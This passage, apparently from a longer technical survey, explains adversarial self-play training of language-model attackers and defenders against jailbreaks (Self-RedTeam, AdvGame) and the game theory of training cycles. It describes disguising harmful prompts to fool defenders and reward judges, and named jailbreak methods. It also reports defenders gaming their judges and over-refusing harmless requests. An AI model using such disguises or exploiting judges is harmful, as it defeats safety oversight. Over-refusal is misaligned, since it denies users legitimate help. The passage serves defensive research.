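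The scoring has a less obvious gap when the judge is fooled. If a harmful prompt is disguised so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, the attacker loses its point for keeping the harmful label, and the defender gains one for not refusing. Even if the judge labels the reply harmful, the attacker finishes with −1, compared with 3 for a cruder disguise that fooled only the defender. The rewards therefore steer the attacker away from disguises that work on both models, and a defender trained this way will train on few of them.

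### What the learning attacker added

Self-RedTeam made all five models that Liu and colleagues trained more resistant to most attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts that worked fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The two models still answered 96.9% and 93.6% of the disguised harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of an idealized version of the game would give every prompt a response that the judge rates as safe, but the trained models are far from that.

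To find out what the attacker contributed, the researchers trained other copies only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The main versions of both methods also included ordinary chat examples, which preserve the model's conversational ability. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Test | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
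| | WildGuardTest | 30.3% | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| | DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| | WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| | WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
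| | DAN | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play added nothing on DAN for any of these models, and nothing on HarmBench for two of the three. Its most consistent advantage was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. The seeds were its plain requests and the test uses its disguised ones, so the models weren't trained on the test prompts, but one would still expect the biggest gain there. Even on this test, training on fixed prompts accounted for 64% to 90% of the total improvement.

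Self-play looks better without the chat examples. It beat fixed prompts on DAN by 4.0% to 12.2% on Qwen2.5-14B and by 5.8% to 12.4% on the 7B model, although it did worse on Llama. But without those examples, both methods badly damaged the Qwen models' conversational ability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, the 14B model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% with self-play and to 22.5% with fixed prompts.

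Another weakness of the comparison is that the fixed prompts were apparently the seeds without any rewriting, so the defender trained on them never practised on disguised requests. In self-play, the prompts are disguised and the attacker writing them is learning. Self-play also generates 50% more training examples and, without the chat data, takes 44% to 48% longer. A fair test of whether the attacker's learning helps would use, for comparison, an attacker that rewrites prompts but doesn't improve. Paulus and colleagues later ran such a test.

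Letting the defender learn had a much clearer effect on the variety of attacks. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a defender that never changed, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or context. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

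The researchers summarize this with the entropy of the distribution, where *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The quantity 2ᴴ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender also drifted off topic, repeatedly writing disinformation campaigns from unrelated seeds. Only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's harmful-or-harmless label.

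The attacks are probably more varied mostly because a story stops working once the defender learns to recognize it, so the attacker has to find something else. But in self-play the attacker and defender share the same weights, so training the defender also changes the attacker, and this may have kept the attacker from settling on one tactic. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Greater variety also doesn't guarantee a better defender, as the DAN and HarmBench results show.

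The match consists of one prompt and one reply, and the results reflect this. PAIR is an attack method in which a model keeps refining a single prompt after seeing the target's replies. Self-RedTeam cut its success rate by 39% to 51% on the three Qwen models, relative to where it started. X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell by only 9% to 30%:

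| Model | PAIR, before → after | X-Teaming, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

The X-Teaming test covered 50 harmful behaviors, so the improvement on the 7B model amounts to four behaviors. The test is hard because it allowed ten attack plans for each behavior. Still, a defender trained only on single prompts seems to have learned rather little about requests that build up gradually.

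### Did the models learn to please the judge?

Since WildGuard supplied the rewards, the improvement might partly reflect WildGuard's biases. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. They retrained the 7B model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and the model's scores under WildGuard improved on eight of eleven measures. Success rates also fell for the PAIR and X-Teaming attacks, which other judges scored. And the model improved on tests that come with their own labels, including DAN.

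The experiment with Qwen3Guard is the most convincing, because a defender that had merely learned WildGuard's quirks should have lost its advantage when WildGuard took no part in training. But two judges can share a blind spot. Paulus and colleagues tested the 7B model that Liu and colleagues had released, using GPT-4o to judge whether replies were harmful rather than whether the model had refused. On DAN, they found an attack success rate of 36.3% both before and after Self-RedTeam's training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The extra refusals may have replaced replies that were already harmless. On the other tests, the rate still fell with GPT-4o as the judge, from 31.6% to 16.8% on HarmBench and from 69.6% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak.

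Over-refusal is as important to check for as judge exploitation. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without the private reasoning step, only 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks worked, by far the best result for that model, but it answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.4%. That run included both the harmless seeds and the penalty for needless refusals, so these evidently can't always prevent over-refusal.

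### AdvGame: two models and swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues disagree with two of Self-RedTeam's basic choices, one of which is using the same weights for attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks will, with the right prompting, be unsafe as a defender. They also worry that training for one role will interfere with the other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, but the three Qwen models refused at most 0.11%, so shared weights don't always cause this problem. Llama's existing safety training seems to matter more, since Paulus and colleagues saw the same refusals with separate weights and had to use a version of Llama with its safety training removed as their attacker.

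Their second objection is to the zero-sum form, because it can reward the attacker for gibberish. In their own system, AdvGame, a good defender complies with harmless requests and deflects harmful ones, which means offering safe information on a related subject. For the attacker, they swap these two goals instead of reversing the sign:

| Seed | The defender does well if it | The attacker does well if the defender |
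|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflects | Complies |
| Harmless | Complies | Deflects |

A gibberish reply counts as neither complying nor deflecting, so it doesn't help either side. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

This fix is sensible, but the argument doesn't quite fit Self-RedTeam's three labels. If the judge labels a gibberish reply as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets 0 points on a harmful prompt and the full +2 on a harmless one. Self-RedTeam's attacker therefore has little to gain from provoking gibberish. The weakness is that the defender scores no more for a useful answer than for an empty one. The chat examples and a penalty for moving far from the original model have to make up for that.

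*Be Your Own Red Teamer*, by contrast, favors zero-sum rewards. A judge scores each reply from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for a complete safety failure, and one role is rewarded for high scores while the other is rewarded for low ones. The paper argues that this stabilizes training because the two sides can't both raise their rewards without competing. Independent rewards do carry that risk, but AdvGame mostly avoids it by swapping the two sides' goals. Its judge checks for compliance and deflection, and each side is rewarded for the one that the other is not. This makes it hard for both sides to do well at once, though both can still do badly.

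### Judging replies in pairs

AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are poor at assigning consistent scores but better at comparisons, and that inconsistent scores are easier to exploit.

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts. The judge first checks that each prompt is faithful to the seed, which is a stricter test than comparing two labels. An unfaithful prompt cannot win. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better reply in each pair. The judge then compares the two winning replies by the attacker's criterion, and the prompt that produced the preferred reply wins. The attacker therefore faces a slightly better defender than the real one, because the judge has already discarded the weaker replies.

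Both models learn from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt *x* with a winning reply *y*\_w and a losing reply *y*\_l, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π\_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current model gives reply *y*, π\_ref is the same probability under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss shrinks as the winning reply becomes more likely, and the losing reply less likely, relative to the original model. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

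AdvGame also keeps a slowly moving average of each model's weights. After every training step *t*, the averaged weights θ̄ move part of the way toward the current weights θ:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_t$$

The averaged models write all the prompts and replies used in training, and they are also the finished models. This is meant to keep each side from reacting too strongly to the opponent's latest change. It works with DPO because DPO can train a model on replies that a somewhat different model wrote.

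### How well AdvGame's defender did

Paulus and colleagues tested their defender alongside Self-RedTeam's. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B. The upper half uses fixed prompts. In the lower half, each method attacks the model under test directly, using behaviors from HarmBench. TAP is related to PAIR and explores several lines of attack at once, while GCG uses the target's internal workings to find usually unreadable strings of text. The last row shows AdvGame's own attacker with ten tries per behavior.

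| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame has a very large advantage except on GCG, where Self-RedTeam did slightly better. Paulus and colleagues designed the defence against readable attacks and suggest separate filters for unreadable ones. The Qwen defender kept its general knowledge and still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

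Results on Llama-3.1-8B were more mixed. Attack success rates fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak and from 42.5% to 9.1% for PAIR, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. Three published defences built on a very similar Llama model all kept DAN's success rate at 1% or below. AdvGame's Llama defender also answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. The researchers think the Llama attacker was too weak to write harmless requests that convincingly resemble jailbreaks, so the defender had too little practice with them.

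A low attack success rate can also be misleading on its own, because the defender may be refusing harmless prompts as well. One version of AdvGame used scores and GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section. PAIR, TAP and GCG attacks succeeded against its Llama defender between 7.6% and 9.4% of the time, the lowest rates for any Llama model in the study, but the defender also refused more than half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

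The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uneven. Liu and colleagues trained on four graphics processors for about two to four hours, while AdvGame used sixteen of the same type for up to 48 hours, so it may have had 50 to 100 times as much computation. In the Llama runs, AdvGame's judge also had 70 billion weights, compared with 7 billion for WildGuard, Self-RedTeam's judge. Paulus and colleagues tested the original Qwen version of Self-RedTeam but trained the Llama version themselves from the published code. Their copy answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6%. The different judges may explain some of that gap, but a competitor's rerun of a method is often weaker than the original.

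### How much of the gain came from the contest

Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of AdvGame at a time, again on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the share of the full method's improvement over the original model that each version kept, as a range across the three tests.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | – |
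| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 100% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 82–99% |
| Judge scores replies separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 60–65% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 33–43% |

The attacker in the third row still rewrote the seeds. It had learned to produce prompts in the right format but was not rewarded for beating the defender. Self-RedTeam lacked this control. The defender trained against this attacker kept most of the improvement, while removing pairwise judging or weight averaging reduced the improvement far more.

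A learning attacker still helped on WildJailbreak, where it roughly halved the share of attacks that got through, from 16.6% to 8.5%. That reduction would matter to a developer who has already made the easy improvements. All three tests use fixed prompts, but a learning attacker should help most against opponents that adapt. Paulus and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attacks PAIR, TAP or GCG on the defender trained against a frozen attacker. Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with training against frozen attackers, at a much larger scale, and judge self-play the most scalable way to improve robustness.

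But the ablation shows that most of the improvement AdvGame reports on these tests came from practising on rewritten requests, both harmful and harmless, with a good judge and a stable training method. A developer could do all of that with an attacker that never improves. Self-RedTeam's results are similar, since training on fixed prompts without any disguises produced most of its gain on WildJailbreak and all of its gain on DAN.

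When the judge scored replies one at a time, both players' rewards looked better during training, but the finished defender did worse on every safety test. A smaller judge, with 7 billion weights instead of 32 billion, also produced higher rewards, which the researchers read as a sign that the models were exploiting it. Rewards from different judges aren't strictly comparable, but rising rewards are poor evidence that a defender is getting safer.

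Pairwise judging only partly solves the problem. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attacks could manipulate both kinds of judge, and that the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions made a large difference. Paulus and colleagues say that a better scoring judge might close part of the gap. Weight averaging also has mixed results. It greatly improved the DPO version, but with GRPO it raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%, which is worse than the original model.

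None of these experiments isolates the effects of swapped rewards and separate weights, the choices Paulus and colleagues argue for most forcefully. The closest test is the GRPO version, which uses both but scores replies individually, as Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen, its attack success rates were 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, compared with 16.8%, 41.1% and 36.3% for Self-RedTeam. Only the WildJailbreak difference is large, and the extra computation could account for some of it. Unstable training may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage here, although its training did stabilize in the contest Bullwinkel and colleagues ran with the same Qwen model.

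## Why rounds of attack and defence may repeat without progress

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' contest, the scores rose and fell for hundreds of steps before settling. Such swings could occur because both models were improving and repeatedly overtaking each other, or because they were cycling through the same strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose the defender starts out always showing rock. The attacker trains against it and learns to show paper. The defender now loses every match, so it trains against paper and learns to show scissors, and the loop continues:

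| Round | Defender | Attacker trained against it | Defender's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 1 |

Each time the loser is trained, it goes from losing every match to winning every match. Yet the defender in round 4 is the same as the defender in round 1, and its exploitability has stayed at 1, the worst possible value, throughout. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often has an exploitability of 0, but the loop never reaches that strategy. Against an opponent that always shows paper, for example, the equal mixture earns 0 on average and scissors earns 1, so training favors scissors.

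### Answering the opponent's whole history

In fictitious play, a method that George Brown described in 1951, each player responds to all the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played rock *r* times, paper *p* times and scissors *s* times, rock would have scored *s* − *p* against those moves, paper *r* − *s*, and scissors *p* − *r*. The player plays the move with the highest total.

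If both players start with rock and keep their current sign when there is a tie, they make identical choices: rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. From the first scissors run onward, each run is three rounds longer than the one before. The table shows the totals at the end of each run and the exploitability of a player who picks signs at random in those proportions.

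| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |

The players still repeat the same cycle, but more and more slowly, and the long-run frequencies approach one third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach optimal play in every two-player zero-sum game, as the online notes *Fictitious Play* recount. Convergence can be slow. In this example, exploitability takes about 6,600 rounds to fall below 0.01, and *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* proves that in some games the frequencies can still be far from any equilibrium after an exponential number of rounds.

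The guarantee also applies only to the mixture. In any given round, each player shows a single sign and is as exploitable as before. To get the benefit, a developer would have to keep every saved defender and pick one at random for each match, but developers usually deploy one model.

Robinson's theorem also doesn't cover games that aren't zero-sum, which include many contests between language models. In 1964 the mathematician Shapley constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' interests partly coincide. Fictitious play circles the equilibrium of that game indefinitely without getting closer. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a way to compute which cycles of this kind are stable.

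### The same circle in small steps

Training changes a neural network's weights a little at a time, following the gradient, which is the direction in which the score improves fastest. The network therefore changes strategy gradually, whereas a player of rock-paper-scissors can jump from rock to scissors. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses the smallest contest between players that learn gradually. The defender chooses a number *x*, the attacker chooses a number *y*, and the defender's loss is *xy*. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only their own number.

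The slope of *xy* is *y* in the defender's direction and *x* in the attacker's. If both take a step of size *h* at the same moment, *x* becomes *x* − *hy* and *y* becomes *y* + *hx*. The squared distance from equilibrium is then

$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 + *h*², and play spirals outward. With *h* = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Infinitely small steps would follow a circle around the equilibrium, but a step of any finite size follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle.

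If the players take turns, the attacker responds to the defender's new position, and *y* becomes *y* + *h*(*x* − *hy*). The quantity *x*² + *y*² − *hxy* then stays constant. As long as *h* is below 2, the players therefore move along an ellipse around the equilibrium, without spiralling away from it or ever reaching it. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version of this result for zero-sum games of this form.

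The first of three standard corrections is to keep a running average of all the positions so far. When the players take turns, this average approaches the equilibrium even though the players keep circling it. Averaging fails if they move simultaneously, because the spiral grows faster than the average can cancel it out. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) covers games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players choose probabilities and the equilibrium uses every option. It shows that with turns and small enough steps, the upper limit on the average's error after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. Ten times as many rounds cut this limit by a factor of ten, while the fictitious play example above needs about a hundred times as many for the same gain.

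AdvGame uses a moving average of weights, which gradually discards old values. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) points out that the theory behind averaging doesn't justify applying it to the weights of deep networks, because their losses lack the bowl shape the theory assumes. Averaging can still help, since AdvGame lost more than half its improvement without it. But that result doesn't establish that cycling was the problem.

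Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from some fixed point. If each player in the *xy* game pays a penalty of μ/2 times the square of its own number, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-h\mu)^2+h^2$$

With *h* = 0.1 and μ = 0.2 this is 0.97, so play spirals inward. Here the penalty pulls toward the equilibrium, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance. A penalty for leaving the original model, which several of the language-model contests use, may instead make the players settle between the equilibrium and the original model. When Daskalakis and colleagues tried a penalty that limits how steep the second network's output can be, the cycle narrowed but did not disappear. Giving that network several training steps for each one the first received had the same effect.

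Optimistic steps use the latest change in the gradient to predict the next one. If *g*ₜ is the defender's gradient at step *t*, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2h\,g_t+h\,g_{t-1}$$

This is an ordinary step plus a correction for how much the gradient has just changed. The opponent's movement causes that change, so the player is in effect responding to where the opponent is heading. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, with this method, the players' latest positions converge in games like *xy*, as well as their averages. A related method takes a trial step and uses the gradient there to make the real step. Gidel and colleagues show that each real step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − *h*² + *h*⁴, which is about 0.99 when *h* is 0.1.

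Daskalakis and colleagues also got better results with optimistic steps when they trained networks to generate DNA sequences and small images. The convergence proofs don't carry over to language models that learn from rewards, because the gradients are noisy estimates from a limited number of attempts and the losses are nothing like *xy*.

### Games with a ranking and games without one

Circling would not be a problem if beating the latest opponent meant beating all the earlier ones too. Whether it does depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(*v*, *w*) for how well player *v* does against player *w*, with positive numbers for wins and negative ones for losses. A game is *transitive* if every player has a rating *f* that determines all the results:

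$$\varphi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

A game is *cyclic* if every player's results average zero over all opponents, so wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

In its proof that the split is unique, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the two by using each player's average result as its rating. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain. If player A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A ties with C, then A averages 1 point, B 0 and C −1, counting each player as tied with itself.

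| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The remainder, worth 2 points, is cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, but is hard to see because the overall results look like a ranking. Few games are purely ranked or purely cyclic, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) likewise places real games on a spectrum between the two.

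Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game. Balduzzi and colleagues note that it assumes a player that beats its predecessor will also beat all earlier ones, which is true in a transitive game but can fail in any other. Their theorem requires both players to come from the same pool and have interchangeable roles. A jailbreaking model and a chatbot have different roles, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but the same failure can occur. The chatbot may learn to resist current attacks in a way that makes it vulnerable again to an earlier kind.

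### Telling progress from repetition

A defender's win rate against its current opponent can't show whether the defender is improving, because the opponent keeps changing too. If the defender wins half its matches in every round, both models might be improving at the same pace, standing still or returning to earlier strategies. If its win rate rises, the attacker may have got worse. The rise and fall of attack success in OpenAI's GPT-Red is ambiguous for the same reason.

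Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs met this problem long before language models. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studies it with three small number games. The paper distinguishes a player's perceived performance, measured against its current opponents, from its performance by an outside measure. In a game with cycles, a population can seem to improve at every step while making no lasting progress by the outside measure.

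The usual solution is to save every version of both models and play them all against one another. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders in the 1990s, introduced an early version, in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents from that generation and all earlier ones. A full table of results is called a cross-play matrix. The two matrices below are invented, and each number is the percentage of matches the defender wins. Attacker A1 trained against defender D1, then D2 trained against A1, then A2 against D2, and so on.

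Progress:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| D3 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| D4 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

Repetition:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| D2 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| D3 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| D4 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

The two matrices are identical on the diagonal and just below it, where the results seen during training are. In both, the defender wins 20% of matches after each attacker turn and 80% after each defender turn. The matrices differ in the other cells. In the A1 column of the first matrix, the defender's win rate rises from 20% to 80%, 90% and 95%. In the second, it rises from 20% to 80%, then falls to 50% and 20%, because D4 has lost what D2 learned.

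Even the first matrix isn't evidence of a robust defender, since D4 still loses 80% of its matches against the attacker trained to beat it. If the defender were becoming hard to beat, the diagonal would rise too, or each attacker would need more training to do equally well. A matrix also includes only saved opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that a player who seems outclassed may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. For example, paper looks stronger than rock in a table that leaves out scissors.

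Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published plots of the kind Cliff and Miller proposed. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were a patchwork of irregular stripes and rectangles. None had the regular diagonal bands that Cliff and Miller had predicted for cycling.

Cartlidge and Bullock produced the bands by evolving two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, whose genes set the probability of each sign. Over 256 generations, the populations cycled through the three signs about once every 40 generations. But they also showed that the patchwork can come from either irregular cycling or random drift, where strategies change without any pattern of response. They recommend also examining the strategies themselves. For a language model, this would mean checking whether the attacker is returning to tactics it used in earlier rounds. Tseng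 and colleagues also played their saved Go attackers and defenders against one another.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Sakana AI tested what happens when each new player has to beat more of its predecessors. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game whose players are short programs, called warriors, in a simulated computer with 8,000 memory addresses. The warriors take turns running one instruction at a time and try to crash one another by overwriting the shared memory. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

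A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the warriors and modifies them. Its weights never change, so all the improvement is in the programs. Each run begins with one warrior, and a round works as follows:

1. The system sets up a grid that sorts warriors by how many parallel threads they start and how much memory they touch. Each cell keeps only the best warrior of its type.
2. It picks a warrior from the grid at random, and the language model rewrites it.
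3. The new warrior fights the champions of earlier rounds, all in the same memory. At each moment, the surviving warriors share the available points equally, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.
4. The new warrior enters its cell if the cell is empty or its occupant scored lower.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the best warrior becomes the round's champion, and the next round begins.

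The grid prevents the search from settling too early on one type of program. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a single cell, the warriors scored worse, especially in later rounds.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs could defeat or tie with 96.3% of the human warriors, but an average program could do so with only 27.9%, so most had learned to beat their training opponent but few others. Without any evolution, a program written by the language model defeated 1.7% of the human warriors on average.

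They then ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors, varying how many earlier champions a new warrior had to face. With a history of one, it faced only the previous champion, as in the loser-trains loop, while with a history of ten it faced every earlier champion. To measure cycling, they counted sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A history of ten produced 77% fewer of these sets than a history of one.

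The warriors also became more general. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written warriors not used in training, and the share they defeated or tied with rose over the rounds for every history length. One of the best, chosen by the researchers as an example, defeated 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4.4%.

The programs improved even with a history of one. Unlike the rock-paper-scissors example, Core War probably has a substantial transitive part, since some programs are simply better written than others, and a run can make progress on that part while going in circles on the rest. These runs also had more memory than the loser-trains loop, because every search started with all the earlier champions in its grid. A strategy that had stopped winning was therefore still available to build on.

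Warriors from the 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against all 317 human opponents. Their source code did not become more similar, so the runs were finding different ways to write programs that performed similarly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The effect is weak, however, and shows up only in statistics over many runs. On the trend the researchers fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

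Within each run, the champions' behavior changed less and less from round to round. When the history is long, the method itself partly causes this. A new champion makes up half the opposition when there are two opponents but only a tenth when there are ten, so the task changes less each time. A full history therefore suppresses cycles but gives less weight to the newest opponent, and training against a league of opponents involves the same trade-off.

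The 317 human warriors are a fixed test, and none was written to beat these particular champions. In the single-round experiment, searches aimed at individual human warriors produced a set of specialists that could defeat or tie with nearly all of them. A search aimed at one of the evolved champions might find its weakness just as easily.

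## Overfitting to the opponent, and training against many opponents

Most of the Core War programs that Kumar and colleagues evolved against a single human-written warrior could beat that warrior and few others. A player *overfits to the opponent* when it wins often against the opponent it trained against but does badly against equally strong opponents it has not faced. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

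Overfitting, forgetting and cycling can all make a defender lose after it seemed to have improved. An overfitted defender may lose without any forgetting or cycling, because it never faced the strategy that beats it. A cross-play matrix from one training run can expose forgetting and cycling because it includes the old attackers, but it can easily miss overfitting because all the attackers in it developed alongside the same defenders.

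Training against saved copies of old attackers directly counters forgetting and tends to suppress cycles, but it may do little against an attack that none of them uses.

### Pairing players from separate runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect at DeepMind. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small grid, where an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. If *D̄* is the average score of pairs that trained together and *Ō* is the average for mixed pairs, the proportional loss is

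$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D}-\bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

On one map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, while pairs that had not trained together scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of the game, the scores were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 72%. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about walking to a destination, the loss was about 2% or less. Lanctot and colleagues presume that those games need no coordination between the agents.

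These scores combine both agents' points, and agents lost no points for being hit. A lower total therefore means fewer hits but doesn't show that one side was outplayed. The experiment is good evidence that agents adapt to a particular partner, but it doesn't measure how much a defender would lose in a zero-sum contest, where the two scores always add up to zero.

Bansal and colleagues saw overfitting in more directly competitive games. After very long training, their simulated fighters did well against their own opponent but not against opponents from a run with a different random seed. To reduce this, the researchers trained three sumo wrestlers together, drawing each wrestler's opponents from the whole pool. The best humanoid wrestler from the pool did much better than the best of three trained separately. When the wrestlers were four-legged "ants", the two did about equally well, possibly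 because ants from different runs fight in much the same way.

Unlike the laser tag agents, which had overfitted to one partner, the simulated humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked could beat a range of opponents. They still lost to attackers trained specifically against them. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, one attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other wrestlers, the approach won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

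The runner in You Shall Not Pass overfitted to its opponent when Gleave and colleagues retrained it. It then coped with the old blocker but not with a new one. The new blocker could also beat the original runner, so the second weakness had been there from the start, and retraining had repaired only the one that the first blocker exploited.

A fresh attacker is thus a harder test than an attacker from another run, because it has trained against the defender it faces. A defender that withstands attackers from other runs can still lose to a fresh one. Training can also go wrong when the attacker is too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots to move reliably, warns that an attacker in a zero-sum contest may stop improving, which leaves the defender overfitted to it.

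### Sampling past opponents

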